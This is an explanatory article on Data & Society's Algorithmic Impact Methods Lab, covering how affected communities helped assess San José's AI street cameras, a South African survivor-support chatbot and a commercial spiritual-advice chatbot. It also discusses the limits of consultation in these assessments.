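# Data & Society's AIMLab: involving affected communities in assessing AI systems

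## Why AIMLab wants affected people to help define harm

The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab (AIMLab) is a research project of Data & Society, an independent nonprofit institute in New York that studies the social effects of data-driven technology and automation. The lab develops ways for people to help assess automated systems that may affect them, preferably before the systems are in use. Data & Society (2023) announced the launch on 10 May 2023, with part of the funding from the Open Society Foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment. The lab grew out of AI on the Ground, a research programme under Jacob Metcalf. That July Data & Society (2023) appointed Tamara Kneese, who had worked on green software at Intel, as project director. She joined Metcalf, qualitative researcher Ranjit Singh and participatory methods specialist Meg Young. Young later directed the project and now runs the institute's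 work on public participation, according to her Data & Society staff page, *Program Director, AI Civics*.

In its launch statement, the lab said its main aim was to develop, test and spread methods for assessing AI systems, and that publishing assessments of particular systems was secondary. Metcalf told Semafor the work was urgent because several state and federal bills would have required technology companies to assess their systems before deployment, yet nobody knew how to do it. He feared that without tested methods that took account of affected people, the companies would "get to grade their own homework". The lab has since run pilots with the city of San José, a South African nonprofit and a commercial wellness company, all summarised in Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*. It drew on these pilots to produce a free guide, Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment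 Toolkit* (2026). Most of the evidence about this work comes from the lab's own reports.

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a documented process, usually carried out before deployment, for identifying what an automated system may do to people and how to respond. Suppose a company plans to buy software that ranks job applicants. The assessors would describe what the software does and what data it uses, ask which applicants might lose out, compare the likely results with those of hiring without it, and name who must deal with any problems. The firm that built the software is the developer, the company that uses it is the deployer, and the applicants are affected people, even though they never use the software themselves.

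A technical audit is usually narrower. An auditor compares a system's performance with a benchmark, such as the developer's own specification or a legal standard, and judges whether the gap is acceptable. The hiring software might pass an accuracy audit and still do harm. In *Assembling Accountability*, a 2021 Data & Society report, Emanuel Moss, Metcalf and three co-authors named this problem the "specification dilemma" and illustrated it with facial recognition. Police have wrongly arrested people after a faulty match, which is a failure of accuracy. But even a system that matches every face correctly can frighten people away from a protest, a harm that accuracy scores don't measure.

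### How a harm becomes an impact

The lab's case for involving affected people rests on that report and on a paper that the same five researchers published in the same year. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues begin by distinguishing harms from impacts. A harm is an injury that someone suffers, and an impact is what an assessment measures in its place. With the hiring software, the impact might be a difference in error rates between men and women, while the harm is a woman's unfair exclusion from a job. Harms depend on the circumstances of the person who suffers them, whereas impacts have to be standard enough to measure and compare. Measuring an impact also requires a baseline, so assessors compare the world with the project to an imagined world without it.

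Somebody therefore has to choose which measurable impacts stand in for harms. Environmental assessors, for example, estimate the pollutants in a river to stand in for the illness, spoiled crops and lost enjoyment of the water that people downstream experience. A long research tradition connects those measurements to those harms. Assessors of algorithms have less research to rely on. Their best-developed measures concern statistical disparities between groups that US anti-discrimination law protects, so they will most readily find those impacts.

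Metcalf and his co-authors give two examples of what can be overlooked. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a scoring tool helps child-welfare staff decide which reports of abuse to investigate. It predicts whether someone will refer the child to the agency again and whether officials will place the child in foster care. Virginia Eubanks, who studied the tool, objected that both events reflect how a community and its agencies respond to families, rather than abuse itself. If those responses are biased, the score will repeat the bias.

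The other example is an actual impact assessment. In 2018 Facebook commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility to examine its effect on human rights in Myanmar, after more than half a million Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh and critics had accused the platform of a key role in the conflict. The consultants reported impacts on rights such as security, privacy and freedom of expression, but Metcalf and colleagues point out that the consultants did not mention the refugee crisis. The case also complicates the argument for participation, because the consultants had interviewed roughly 60 potentially affected people and other stakeholders. Interviews alone did not ensure that the findings included people's injuries. The consultants took their categories from international human-rights documents and had to fit what they heard into them.

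Assessors cannot easily check whether they have missed something. A company that assesses its system for harms can only defend the assessment as adequate by pointing to the harms it found. The 2021 paper calls this circular reasoning the "assessor's regress". It proposes resolving the problem through agreement among people with different kinds of knowledge, reached before a body with authority to act. Regulators lack close contact with the communities concerned, companies have no outside judge, and independent auditors seldom see the design documents. Affected people bring experiential expertise, which is knowledge gained from living with a problem or working on its front line. They know which injuries recur and what people already do to avoid them. The paper does not treat this knowledge as sufficient, and it calls for paying those who supply it.

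The argument is also about authority. The researchers use the sociologist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an "actor" must explain its conduct to a "forum" that can question it and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A company that assesses its own product and then decides which findings to act on is both actor and forum. Over time it may also come to decide for itself what counts as compliance. On this view, voluntary audits and promises of transparency can do some good, but they do not amount to accountability.

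These arguments rest on the history of other fields and a few chosen cases. They give good reason to doubt that a developer alone will look for the right harms, but they do not measure how much an assessment improves when affected people join in.

### The parts of an assessment regime

*Assembling Accountability* compares five older kinds of assessment (fiscal, environmental, human-rights, data-protection and privacy) and identifies ten components common to all of them. One of its examples is a gas-drilling project in Wyoming, where Anadarko Petroleum wanted in 2014 to drill dozens of wells on federal land. Environmental law was the *source of legitimacy*, and the choice of federal land was the *catalysing event* that made an assessment compulsory. The *actor and forum* were Anadarko and the federal Bureau of Land Management, which could refuse a permit. The *time frame* was the period before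 construction. Anadarko hired consultants as *assessors*, whose *method* was to survey soil, water, wildlife and archaeological remains. They graded the *impacts* by severity. The bureau gave *public access* to the resulting statement and held a *public consultation* in which anyone could comment. The tenth component, *harms and redress*, covers the injuries themselves and what the people who suffer them can do in response.

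Data & Society's researchers describe several ways public consultation goes wrong. Organisers may use people's time and knowledge without paying them. They may hold a meeting only because they are required to, with no intention of changing anything. The people with the most to lose may be unable to attend, or may not know that the system exists. Kneese, in an essay for Data & Society (2024), adds that researchers tend to call on the same advocacy groups repeatedly, and that the word "community" can hide disagreements and differences of power among the people it covers. The choice of participants therefore affects which harms are identified.

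The choice of assessor matters for a similar reason. Anadarko's consultants worked for Anadarko, but a public agency with its own powers scrutinised what they wrote. The consultants in Myanmar also worked for a client, but no such agency scrutinised their work. The 2021 report recommends paying assessors from other sources or pooling funds, so that their income does not depend on pleasing a company. But an independent assessor still needs to see how a system works, and a company can refuse to show this to an outsider it does not trust.

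Redress varies more than any other part. When the city of Menlo Park, California, commissioned a study of how a new development would affect the city's budget, residents who disliked the eventual decision could only vote against the council at the next election. Environmental law gives opponents a stronger tool because they can challenge an assessment in court as inadequate, as opponents of the Dakota Access oil pipeline did with some success. Agencies have also learned from decades of such lawsuits what an adequate assessment must contain. Without a similar route, telling an assessor about a likely harm gives people no means of stopping it.

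### The risk of a rubber stamp

Even a serious impact study can neglect what residents most fear and still help justify a project. Kneese gives the example of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, drawing on a 1991 article by the environmental scholar Rabel Burdge. In 1970, before construction began, researchers prepared an environmental impact statement under the new National Environmental Policy Act. They weighed effects on wildlife, ecosystems and human cultures against the benefits of development, and looked for ways to reduce the damage. Inuit leaders feared that the construction and the influx of labourers would alter entire ways of life. The researchers considered ecological effects on people but did not fully examine these social consequences. The Department of the Interior pressed for the pipeline because the country needed oil, and Kneese writes that supporters used the statement to justify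 construction. Her short account cannot show that a fuller study would have changed the decision.

AIMLab could end up in the same position as those researchers. Kneese said that one of the lab's biggest concerns was to avoid even appearing to rubber-stamp harmful systems. But the lab has to try its methods on real systems to develop them, and it depends for those systems on companies and governments that want their projects to go ahead.

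Data & Society's *The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* (2024) sets out the team's precautions. The team does not endorse any system or certify it as safe, because it believes nobody can know the full range of a system's consequences. "We are not consultants," its members write; they describe their partners' workplaces as research sites where both sides experiment with methods. They also screen partners with a written template that prompts a frank conversation about who makes decisions, who holds power and how much an outside nonprofit can take on. The answers help the team judge whether a project is worthwhile or too risky. By 2024 the team preferred to call its work "impact engagement", a name that stresses a continuing relationship with communities.

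These rules bind the lab but not its partners, and the team admits that it often has no final say in outcomes. A deployer could host a workshop, ignore what participants said and still announce, without a certificate from the lab, that it had consulted the public. Because the lab screens its partners, it will probably never study the companies least willing to discuss power and decision-making. The lab's summary of its pilots acknowledges a larger weakness, which is that findings risk becoming symbolic unless news coverage or a policy mandate backs them. The evidence that the lab can still influence decisions is the team's own report that some unnamed partners said its presence allowed them to say no, slow a timetable or argue for abandoning a system altogether.

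### The case for shorter forms

Many practitioners want something quicker, mostly for practical reasons rather than to evade scrutiny. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (Ashar, Ginena and colleagues, 2024) analysed 107 assessments and eight interviews at an audio-streaming platform that operates in more than 180 countries. Companies of that size may run hundreds of models at once. The platform's product teams filled in a template of more than two dozen questions about their data, their recommendation design and possible unequal outcomes. Using the same form for every system let the company check them all against the same basic rules and pick out those that needed closer study. Even so, the teams struggled to measure fairness, work with ageing infrastructure and find staff time. Holding workshops with listeners and musicians for each of the 107 systems would have taken much more work.

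Regulation adds to the demand for uniform paperwork. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template*, worked with 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts because companies need to document their compliance with the rules, and existing reports were not based closely on those rules. Kneese accepts much of this, writing that an assessment has to be relatively efficient and work across many technologies and settings.

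Canada's government adopted a form of this kind in 2019. Federal agencies answer questions online, such as whether the effects of a decision are reversible, and the software converts their answers into a risk score that makes it easy to sort systems into tiers. Critics objected that yes-or-no answers don't show how an official arrived at them. The country's defence department later decided it did not have to submit an assessment for software used in diversity hiring, because the software did not make the final decision on a candidate.

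A short form and a long conversation could be used in sequence. Ashar and colleagues describe their template as a way to find systems that deserve deeper or external review, and they identify the lack of direct engagement with people who may have experienced harm as a gap in current practice. The first step is the weak point because the developer's own staff fill in the form. If none of them has imagined a harm, it will not trigger the review that might have found it.

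### What the law requires in late 2026

Legislators have so far required documentation more firmly than consultation. The EU's AI Act requires a fundamental-rights impact assessment for high-risk systems, mainly from public bodies and private firms that provide public services, according to the original text of *Article 27* at artificialintelligenceact.eu. Deployers must identify the groups their systems are likely to affect, but the original article does not require them to consult those groups. A recital, which is not binding on its own, suggests that deployers could involve the groups' representatives. The duty to carry out the assessment does not apply yet, because amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, the date given in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules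 on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments also bring "greater allowances" for the rights assessment, according to Fazlioglu in *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Older privacy rules already apply to many of the same systems. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires an assessment of high-risk uses of personal data, and the organisation responsible must seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate". In the United States, the E-Government Act of 2002 requires federal agencies to publish privacy impact assessments for systems that handle personal information, but Data & Society's researchers found that consultation under such rules can be reduced to notification.

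## The San José pilot: residents assess a city's street cameras

AIMLab's first pilot concerned a project already under way in San José, California, a city of about a million people. Residents report potholes, rubbish and abandoned vehicles through a non-emergency service called 311, and the city wanted to find such problems before anyone complained. In July 2023 the council directed staff to test whether image-recognition software could help enforce the 72-hour limit on street parking, and the city invited technology companies to take part. That December a city car with cameras began driving periodically through Council District 10, and four companies ran their software on the footage.

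The City of San José's *Detecting Road Issues and Debris in San José*, an example document for other governments, lists six categories for the cameras to find: illegal dumping, graffiti, potholes, parking violations, tent encampments and lived-in vehicles, meaning cars and recreational vehicles (RVs) used as homes. One company's software looked for clues such as litter on the road, lines of parked RVs or a coffee maker on a dashboard, according to Government Technology's April 2024 news report *San Jose Is Using AI to Detect Homeless Camps*.

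San José's published rules for the data, *Data Usage Protocols & Public Comment*, barred staff from using the footage to identify individuals or investigate immigration status, and required them to blur or delete identifying details within a month. Police could not monitor the footage live but could request stored recordings, although the example document had included a promise that the city would store no video. The protocol's authorised uses include parking violations and abandoned vehicles but not tents or lived-in vehicles. The published text dates from an April 2024 update, so it is unclear whether the December 2023 version also omitted them.

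By then the project was national news. On 25 March 2024 (the date given in Currier's *Revealed*, 2024), Todd Feathers reported in a Guardian investigation that San José was training AI to recognise tents and cars with people living inside. Experts believed it was the first experiment of its kind in the country. An Oakland group, the Tech Equity Collaborative, called it dystopian.

According to Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the city's digital privacy office had expected such concerns and was working with AIMLab before the article appeared. By then, the team had heard from many residents, mostly people working for immigrants' rights, and the city had contacted organisations representing homeless people. Young and Kneese do not date the individual sessions or give attendance figures, so it is unknown how much of the consultation came before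 the article.

### What residents asked

The assessment prioritised four groups that research suggested AI vision systems might affect disproportionately: homeless people, Black residents, immigrants and people who commute by bicycle. *Gear Shift*, a Data & Society primer by Young, Fox and colleagues on how governments adopt technology, quotes this description from the city's status report of 20 March 2025. Two community-based organisations, Amigos de Guadalupe and the Vietnamese American Organization, took part in sessions in Spanish and Vietnamese, with interpreters. Participants heard how object detection works and what the city might use it for, discussed their concerns and ideas, and asked the city's Digital Privacy Team questions. The city dealt directly with two other groups, Destination: Home and the Lived Experience Advisory Board of Silicon Valley. The quoted passage names no organisation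 representing Black residents or cyclists.

Residents wanted to know whether the city would use the technology to enforce rules, make streets safer or connect people with services. Many feared that officials would use the locations of tents and lived-in vehicles to penalise people rather than help them find housing. They talked about high rents, long waiting lists for shelters and the shortage of mental-health support, and questioned whether the city was doing enough to prevent displacement.

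The trial software recognised RVs with 70 per cent accuracy and lived-in vehicles with only 12.5 per cent, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which summarises the city's findings. As with facial recognition at protests, greater accuracy would not have removed the danger. Data & Society lists the criminalisation of homelessness among the risks that participants in its pilots identified.

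The Guardian and homelessness advocates also raised this danger, so the workshops were not the only way to discover it. The workshops' more distinctive result may have been the finding that residents wanted road safety. Young and Kneese do not report separately what the homelessness groups told the city, so the published fears about lived-in vehicles may come largely from people who did not live in one.

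### Why the city narrowed the project

The city then shifted its focus from encampments, lived-in vehicles and what it called "vehicle blight" to road safety. *Gear Shift*, published in June 2025, cites the city's status report and credits residents' feedback with "a key role" in the change. In October, Young and Kneese gave more credit to the press, writing that the Guardian had raised many of the same concerns but did more to make the city respond. Young was the lead author of both accounts, so they are not independent. The later one deserves some extra weight because Young and Kneese concede in it that a newspaper achieved more than the lab's own assessment.

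In the April 2024 report, Mayor Matt Mahan still said the city needed to know where all its lived-in vehicles were "so that we can manage them", and the project was expected to start looking for tents soon. City officials also hoped to use the information to send outreach workers to people who needed shelter. According to Young and Kneese, staff told the news outlet SFGate that they would reassess the pilot.

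The city had other reasons to change course. By the time the trial ended in July 2024, the software had failed at the council's original task because it could not track vehicles that moved slightly during the 72 hours. Staff had dropped encampment detection because of limited capacity and privacy concerns. They had also dropped graffiti detection. Pothole detection had strong public support, and the software found potholes with 97 per cent accuracy. In August 2024 the Toyota Mobility Foundation awarded the city $260,000 to detect hazards to cyclists, pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, according to eMobility+'s *San José Awarded $260,000 Grant to Enhance Traffic Safety with AI* (2024).

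These causes probably reinforced one another. Residents had warned the city and suggested a more acceptable use, and the Guardian's coverage made the original plan embarrassing to defend. Because the results were poor, the city lost little by abandoning the plan. The published record doesn't show that the sessions alone would have led the city to do so.

### Whether the change lasted

The second phase mostly kept to road safety. When the City of San José (2025) announced two public webinars in February 2025, it described a search for obstructions in bike lanes and on sidewalks, such as potholes, leaf piles and abandoned vehicles. The city's chief information officer, Khaled Tawfik, had said that the original programme was a response to calls about vehicles that appeared abandoned. Continuing to look for them leaves some room for the problem staff had warned about in their example document,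 that software might wrongly label older cars in poorer areas as abandoned.

The city's announcement of early results on 29 September 2025 was more confusing. *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy* (City of San José, 2025) listed lived-in vehicles among the things the software was "trained to spot". *San Jose pilot program using AI to detect roadway obstructions* (Dorsey, 2025), a local ABC7 report from the same day, also included them. The city's sentence opens with the 2023 launch, so it may describe only the first phase, but it is in the present tense. The city's paragraph on phase two mentions only bike lanes, sidewalks and a model for recognising construction signs and traffic cones.

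Later descriptions do not mention lived-in vehicles. In 2026 a fellow working in San José's city hall wrote in Data-Smart City Solutions' *Fellowship Field Notes* that the cameras could identify conditions such as potholes, graffiti and illegal dumping. Staff had removed graffiti from the first phase along with encampments, so its return shows that categories the city drops can be added back.

The feedback from phase two also had less effect than the project's partners suggested. Lizzette Arias, communications manager at US Ignite, a nonprofit that supported the project, reported that the team introduced controls such as blurring faces because of residents' privacy concerns. But the city's protocol already required blurring in April 2024, before the webinars. She also credited residents with the greater emphasis on bike lanes, which the Toyota grant had already made a priority. Survey respondents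 accepted AI only if humans oversaw it, yet a caption in the same article describes a future system in which nobody needs to check what the AI detects.

Meanwhile, the city acted against lived-in vehicles without the software. Over two months in 2024, transportation staff counted by hand every oversized or probably lived-in vehicle on the streets, according to *San José to Launch Pilot Program Addressing Oversized and Lived-in Vehicles* (Office of Mayor Matt Mahan, 2024). The city then used the counts to set up temporary tow-away zones and direct parking investigations. *Parking and Lived-In Vehicle Enforcement* (Ristow, 2026) reported that the number of RVs and trailers presumed to be occupied fell from about 960 in autumn 2024 to about 385 in spring 2026. Staff towed more than 100 RVs and trailers under the two enforcement programmes.

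Some of the people in those vehicles may have received the help that residents had asked for. Mahan (2026), in *March Budget Message for Fiscal Year 2026-2027*, attributed the decline partly to new interim housing, more RV parking and an RV buyback program, although he acknowledged that the city's two safe parking sites could not meet the need. The counts do not show how many people found housing and how many drove elsewhere. Ristow, the city's transportation director, wrote that the remaining vehicles were more dispersed and moved around more, and that staff would keep looking for technology to help identify and track them. The camera project has largely remained narrower, but this did not stop the enforcement that residents feared.

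### Four lessons for later assessments

Young and Kneese think future assessors should report directly to senior decision-makers. AIMLab's partners in San José were privacy staff, while the council and mayor set the city's goals. Leaders who want to avoid a public outcry might have good reason to act on early warnings. Young and Kneese also value a slower timetable because it gives staff time to hear from residents and reconsider their priorities before a project is well under way.

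Their third recommendation is to work in public. City staff told them that an open assessment, or one posted earlier, could have answered some of the concerns in the Guardian article. Young and Kneese favour open hearings and early publication of findings, with separate sessions for the people most at risk, because someone living in a van, for example, may not want to say so at a public meeting.

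Finally, Young and Kneese suggest alliances with journalists and advocacy groups, which might include briefing reporters or coordinating publication dates. This would give assessors some of the leverage they lacked in San José, but a city that expects them to brief the press may refuse them access. Young and Kneese acknowledge this conflict but don't resolve it.

### Asking before the purchase

*Gear Shift* proposes a different remedy, which is to involve residents before a government starts buying technology. The primer grew out of a two-day workshop of activists, government staff and researchers in New York in October 2024. It covers procurement, the formal process by which governments buy products and services. An agency starts with a goal and translates it into functions a product should perform. It then writes a request for proposals, chooses a vendor and negotiates a contract. By the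 time the request is ready, the agency has usually decided what the problem is and what kind of product will solve it. Residents can still ask for better privacy terms, but they will struggle to change what the product is for.

The main example is electronic visit verification, a type of app that tracks home-care workers paid through Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A 2016 federal law required states to verify who provided care, to whom, when and where, partly to prevent fraud. The apps check workers' locations several times a day and limit where they can provide services. Their developers apparently assumed that care takes place entirely at home. If a worker takes a client grocery shopping, the app can flag the trip as an exception, and the worker's pay may arrive late or not at all. Workers and clients have stayed at home to avoid these problems.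 Alexandra Mateescu, who studied the apps for Data & Society, found that states consulted carers and families too late for them to influence the design.

Talking to a few carers could have exposed the mistaken assumption before anyone wrote the software. Oscar J. Romero Jr., chief information officer at New York City's Civic Engagement Commission and a contributor to the primer, argued that even a phone call would be better than the usual practice. But the example also shows that early consultation has limits. Disability-rights groups, unions and other advocates warned federal and state agencies early enough for them to act, but federal guidance still failed to address their concerns.

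Pilots pose another difficulty because they often bypass procurement and its privacy reviews. Sarah Fox, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and another contributor, observed that agencies rush to launch pilots but feel no similar pressure to end them. San José planned a trial of six to ten weeks and ran it for about eight months. The city consulted residents before any wider purchase, but this was late by the primer's standard, because the council had already chosen the parking problem and staff had drawn up the list of objects.

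### The objection that consultation gives permission

Many activists at the workshop rejected the primer's premise. Young and colleagues report that they argued consultation can become a "permission structure", in which an agency asks for opinions, does what it already intended and then cites the consultation as evidence of legitimacy. Residents who attend may appear to have endorsed the result. AIMLab has the same worry about its own work becoming a rubber stamp, but the activists' argument covers government consultation in general. Others objected that organisations such as Data & Society help to preserve the arrangements that harm marginalised people by publishing proposals that fit comfortably within existing politics.

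Much of this distrust came from experience with local surveillance laws. More than a dozen large US cities have adopted versions of a model law from the American Civil Liberties Union, which requires them to disclose surveillance technologies, assess their effects on civil rights, seek public comment and get the city council's approval. Activists in Los Angeles argued that the law there diverted a campaign to abolish police surveillance into a procedure for approving it, but advocates in other cities found that similar laws significantly slowed the adoption of new systems.

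The primer describes how San Diego installed hundreds of streetlights with cameras and audio recording before many residents knew about them. After protests, the city shut the programme down in 2020, and it later created a surveillance ordinance and a privacy advisory board. In 2024 the streetlights returned with expanded capacity to read licence plates. Police could deploy them in every council district, according to the San Diego Police Department's *Surveillance Impact Report* (2024). "The community consensus is that nobody is listening," said Lilly Irani, a lead organiser of the opposition.

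The San Diego case supports the activists' claim that a formal process can end in the decision they opposed. It does not show that the process caused the cameras' return, since the city might have restored them anyway. San Diego chose and installed the original system before consulting residents, so the case also fits the primer's argument for consulting them earlier. Public protest stopped the streetlight cameras for a time, much as press coverage helped change San José's plans.

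Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation", which has eight rungs, helps explain why people can disagree so sharply about consultation. The bottom two (manipulation and therapy) are not real participation. Arnstein grouped the next three (informing, consultation and placation) as tokenism because officials keep the power to decide. On the top three (partnership, delegation and citizen control), residents share that power or hold it themselves. San José's sessions fit best under consultation because residents influenced the project but had no vote on it. In Long Beach, California, by contrast, the city pays residents to define a problem, issue a call for proposals, evaluate the bids and choose the vendor.

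Young and colleagues sought comments from community-based organisations before publication and left the disagreements in the text. They do not claim to have refuted the activists, and they accept that participation can burden marginalised people and may be inappropriate when a technology is harmful in every form. Their main reply is that surveillance laws have often failed to remove systems already in use but have put more obstacles in the way of new purchases, so residents should have more influence before a city buys a system. That is a good reason to consult residents early, but none of the primer's eight recommendations would give them the power to refuse a purchase.

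## Two chatbot pilots: writing scenarios and testing for failures

AIMLab's next two pilots assessed chatbots, which participants could question for themselves. The first was Zuzi, a web-based service for survivors of gender-based violence in South Africa. The nonprofit Kwanele: Bringing Women Justice, now called Gender Rights in Tech (GRIT), developed it. Kwanele's staff had been helping survivors one at a time over WhatsApp, but they could not meet the demand or answer after hours. Zuzi's main purpose was to explain how to find legal help, apply for a protection order or seek a prosecution. It ran on a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 that had been fine-tuned, or given extra training for a particular use. AIMLab and Bogdana Rakova of the Mozilla Foundation assessed Zuzi between November 2023 and February 2024, according to Data & Society's *Pilot 2 Case Report*.

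### A story about "T"

The team used scenario-writing, a workshop method in which participants write realistic stories about using a system to find out what could go wrong. They held two online sessions of two hours each. In the first, small groups worked on five scenarios about a fictional survivor, whom Data & Society calls "T" and Mozilla Foundation's *Evaluating LLMs Through a Federated Scenario Writing Approach* calls "K". Each group imagined what the survivor would ask the chatbot, how it might answer and which answer would help most. An unexpected event was then added to the story, and the group discussed what could go wrong and what should have happened instead.

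In the second session, participants tried Zuzi itself. They invented their own characters and situations, typed in prompts based on them, and compared the replies with what they had hoped for. They also suggested ways to reduce the risks they found. Rakova's team wanted to turn the stories into goals that Kwanele's engineers could keep checking the chatbot against once it was in use.

The fictional characters let survivors draw on what they knew without presenting it as their own history, but this did not fully protect them. One person felt judged and retraumatised by probing questions that resembled a police interrogation. This is direct evidence of a harm Zuzi could cause, but the team learned of it only because someone suffered it during the assessment.

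### Who took part

Data & Society counts 27 participants: eight social workers and service providers, seven AI researchers and students from a local university, six survivors, two members of the police, two members of the LGBTIAQ+ community, and an unspecified number of Kwanele staff. The numbered groups add up to 25, so the other two were presumably Kwanele staff, although some people may have belonged to more than one group.

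The team did not reach rural survivors outside Kwanele's network, frontline health workers or children, even though many of the test prompts involved children in crisis. The list of people it did not consult also includes police officers, although two police members took part. The list ends with "in remote or non-English-speaking regions", so it may refer only to officers there. Both sessions were in English, which limited what the team could learn about a chatbot that struggled with local slang and other languages.

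Kwanele invited people from its own community, and its staff led the small groups. Survivors may have spoken more freely to people they knew, but some may have hesitated to criticise an organisation that had helped them. Mozilla also had a tie to Kwanele, the chatbot's developer, which was one of the winners of Mozilla's Responsible AI Challenge, according to Mozilla's *Making trustworthy chatbots to support women plagued by violence and abuse*. Participants were still blunt, and some doubted that survivors would feel safe using a chatbot or that AI was the right tool for the job. The ties are more reason to be cautious about the praise, such as the comment that Zuzi was "like an older sister with legal knowledge", than about the criticism.

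### From a scenario to a design change

Neither published account reproduces the stories, but an invented one shows how the method works. Suppose T asks Zuzi how to get a protection order and receives a correct answer. The unexpected event is that T's partner picks up their shared phone and reads the conversation, so a correct answer has put T in danger. Workshop participants warned that abusers could monitor a phone, delete conversations or notice that someone was using the phone more. They asked for clear guidance on using Zuzi discreetly and warnings about protecting sensitive information.

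Zuzi's advice to "talk to someone you trust" also assumed too much about the user's circumstances. Participants found it condescending because many survivors depend on their abuser for money or have nobody they can trust. They wanted Zuzi to suggest shelters, survivor groups and mental-health services instead, a change engineers can make and check.

Other findings were harder to act on. Zuzi told users not to share personal details and then asked where they were so it could recommend services. Dropping the question would protect privacy but make the recommendations less useful, and participants already feared that outdated information about nearby services would give people false hope. They proposed letting users control what they shared. Participants also disagreed about Zuzi's tone. Some called it comforting, while others found "How can I help?" alienating in a crisis and preferred "What's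 on your mind?" Data & Society does not say how many people held each view.

Zuzi's several roles were part of the trouble. Kwanele saw the chatbot as a legal analyst, a crisis social worker and a mental-health therapist, according to Mozilla Foundation. Many participants wanted to be heard and felt dismissed when Zuzi abruptly sent them to another service. Kwanele could word the referral more kindly but would still have to decide whether a chatbot should act as a therapist.

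Some of these concerns predated the pilot. Mozilla Foundation reports that participants at an earlier design workshop with Kwanele had discussed telling users that Zuzi was a machine, connecting them to local social workers and limiting what data went to the police. They had also expected people to feel alienated when the chatbot failed to understand them. The scenario workshops added details that an engineer could use, such as the shared phone and the unhelpful phrase.

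### Testing Zenith with students

AIMLab's third pilot was with a commercial company that Data & Society's *Pilot 3 Case Report* does not name. The company belonged to a private equity firm and connected customers with psychics, life coaches and spiritual experts for paid consultations. Its new chatbot, Zenith, offered tarot readings, astrology, relationship advice and help with stress through several personas. AIMLab tested it with 28 undergraduates at a private university in San Francisco, most of them media studies majors taking a class called Digital Cultures.

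The main method was community red-teaming, in which likely users, rather than security specialists, try to expose a system's failures. Both workshops took place online. In the first, a facilitator shared a screen and the students proposed prompts together, so everyone could see and discuss the same replies. The company then added more personas. In the second workshop, the students tested Zenith alone or in small groups, which produced more detailed findings about how it treated individual users. Because both the format and the chatbot had changed, nobody can tell how much of the extra detail came from the format.

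The students noticed generic or inconsistent replies and wondered whether Zenith remembered past conversations. They asked who could see what they told it, and what it would do if someone mentioned self-harm or abuse. They thought a cheerful tarot reading or career prediction might give people misplaced optimism. They also worried that users would come to depend on Zenith and turn to it instead of friends or professionals. This last worry was a prediction, unlike the account of the survivor who had felt interrogated by Zuzi. A short workshop cannot confirm it, because dependency develops with repeated use.

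The students surprised AIMLab by saying they often found it easier to confide in Zenith than in a stranger, partly because they were used to systems such as ChatGPT. They also remained open to using Zenith as a spiritual guide despite their doubts about privacy, so a warning on the screen might not protect them.

The company's human psychic advisers took no part, although a chatbot that reads tarot cards might replace some of their work and reduce their income. They knew from experience what clients in distress ask a psychic, and could have used that knowledge to test Zenith's replies. AIMLab acknowledges that it did not address the effects on the advisers' jobs. It had chosen students because they resembled Zenith's intended customers, a method that leaves out affected people who aren't customers. It also did not consult younger teenagers, older adults or working professionals.

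### What the developers did with the findings

Kwanele mainly wanted comments that its technical team could use to improve the chatbot's performance. It promised to make Zuzi's answers easier to read and to correct its definitions of abuse, sex and consent. It also agreed to review how Zuzi handled questions about particular regions, and looked into verifying referrals, adding a feedback button and asking for less location data. It made no formal changes during the assessment. Data & Society suggests that the developers may not have been prepared for the deeper question of whether a chatbot was too risky for this purpose.

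Zenith's company was less interested in the risks. It treated the workshops as user testing and focused on refining the personas. One plan was to let customers unlock new characters over time to keep them coming back, which would encourage the habit the students feared. Management wanted a quick launch, and the researchers had no direct influence over the design.

In a statement at the top of Data & Society's report, the product manager recalls that the company had discussed many common-sense safeguards but "brushed aside" the idea of adopting them. The manager found professional documentation of the consequences "empowering as leverage in internal discussions". Staff had therefore already recognised some of the dangers, and the assessment gave them outside support for saying so. The manager does not name a decision that changed as a result.

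Both developers found comments about wording or characters easier to use than objections to the product itself. Kwanele shared the survivors' aims, but Zenith's owners stood to profit from the repeated use that worried the students. Neither report describes outside pressure like the newspaper coverage that pushed San José to narrow its camera project.

### Zuzi after the pilot

GRIT's later work on Zuzi addressed several of the participants' requests. They had asked Kwanele to teach the chatbot sex workers' vocabulary, and GRIT later collected data with sex workers in three provinces, according to Gender Links' *SA*, an article about these workshops. In Trialogue Knowledge Hub's *Gender-responsive monitoring and evaluation in feminist tech spaces*, GRIT's founder, Leonora Tima, describes designing for shared phones and sparing survivors from repeating their stories. Ronel Koekemoer, who led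 a discussion group in the pilot and now heads GRIT's safeguarding work, writes in SAAF's *Bots and Barriers* that GRIT is developing Zuzi with rural communities, young people in underserved schools and Deaf first responders. The pilot had not reached children or most rural survivors.

None of these accounts credits AIMLab. Tima had her own reasons for some of the changes. In the Mozilla interview, which does not mention the scenario workshops, she said many language models were designed for people whose first language is English, while South Africa has 11 main languages. The pilot may have strengthened priorities that GRIT already had.

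GRIT had planned to launch Zuzi fully in mid-2025 but added it to its mobile app that November, according to BBC's *I built this 'AI aunt' for women after family tragedy*. People GRIT consulted had wanted the chatbot to be a warm "aunt figure". Men also used it during testing, some of them victims and others perpetrators who wanted help with their anger. AIMLab's list of participants includes no group chosen to represent them. Lisa Vetten, a South African specialist in gender-based violence, told the BBC she worried about chatbots giving women "very confident answers" to legal problems. Pilot participants had also worried about inaccurate answers to specific legal questions.

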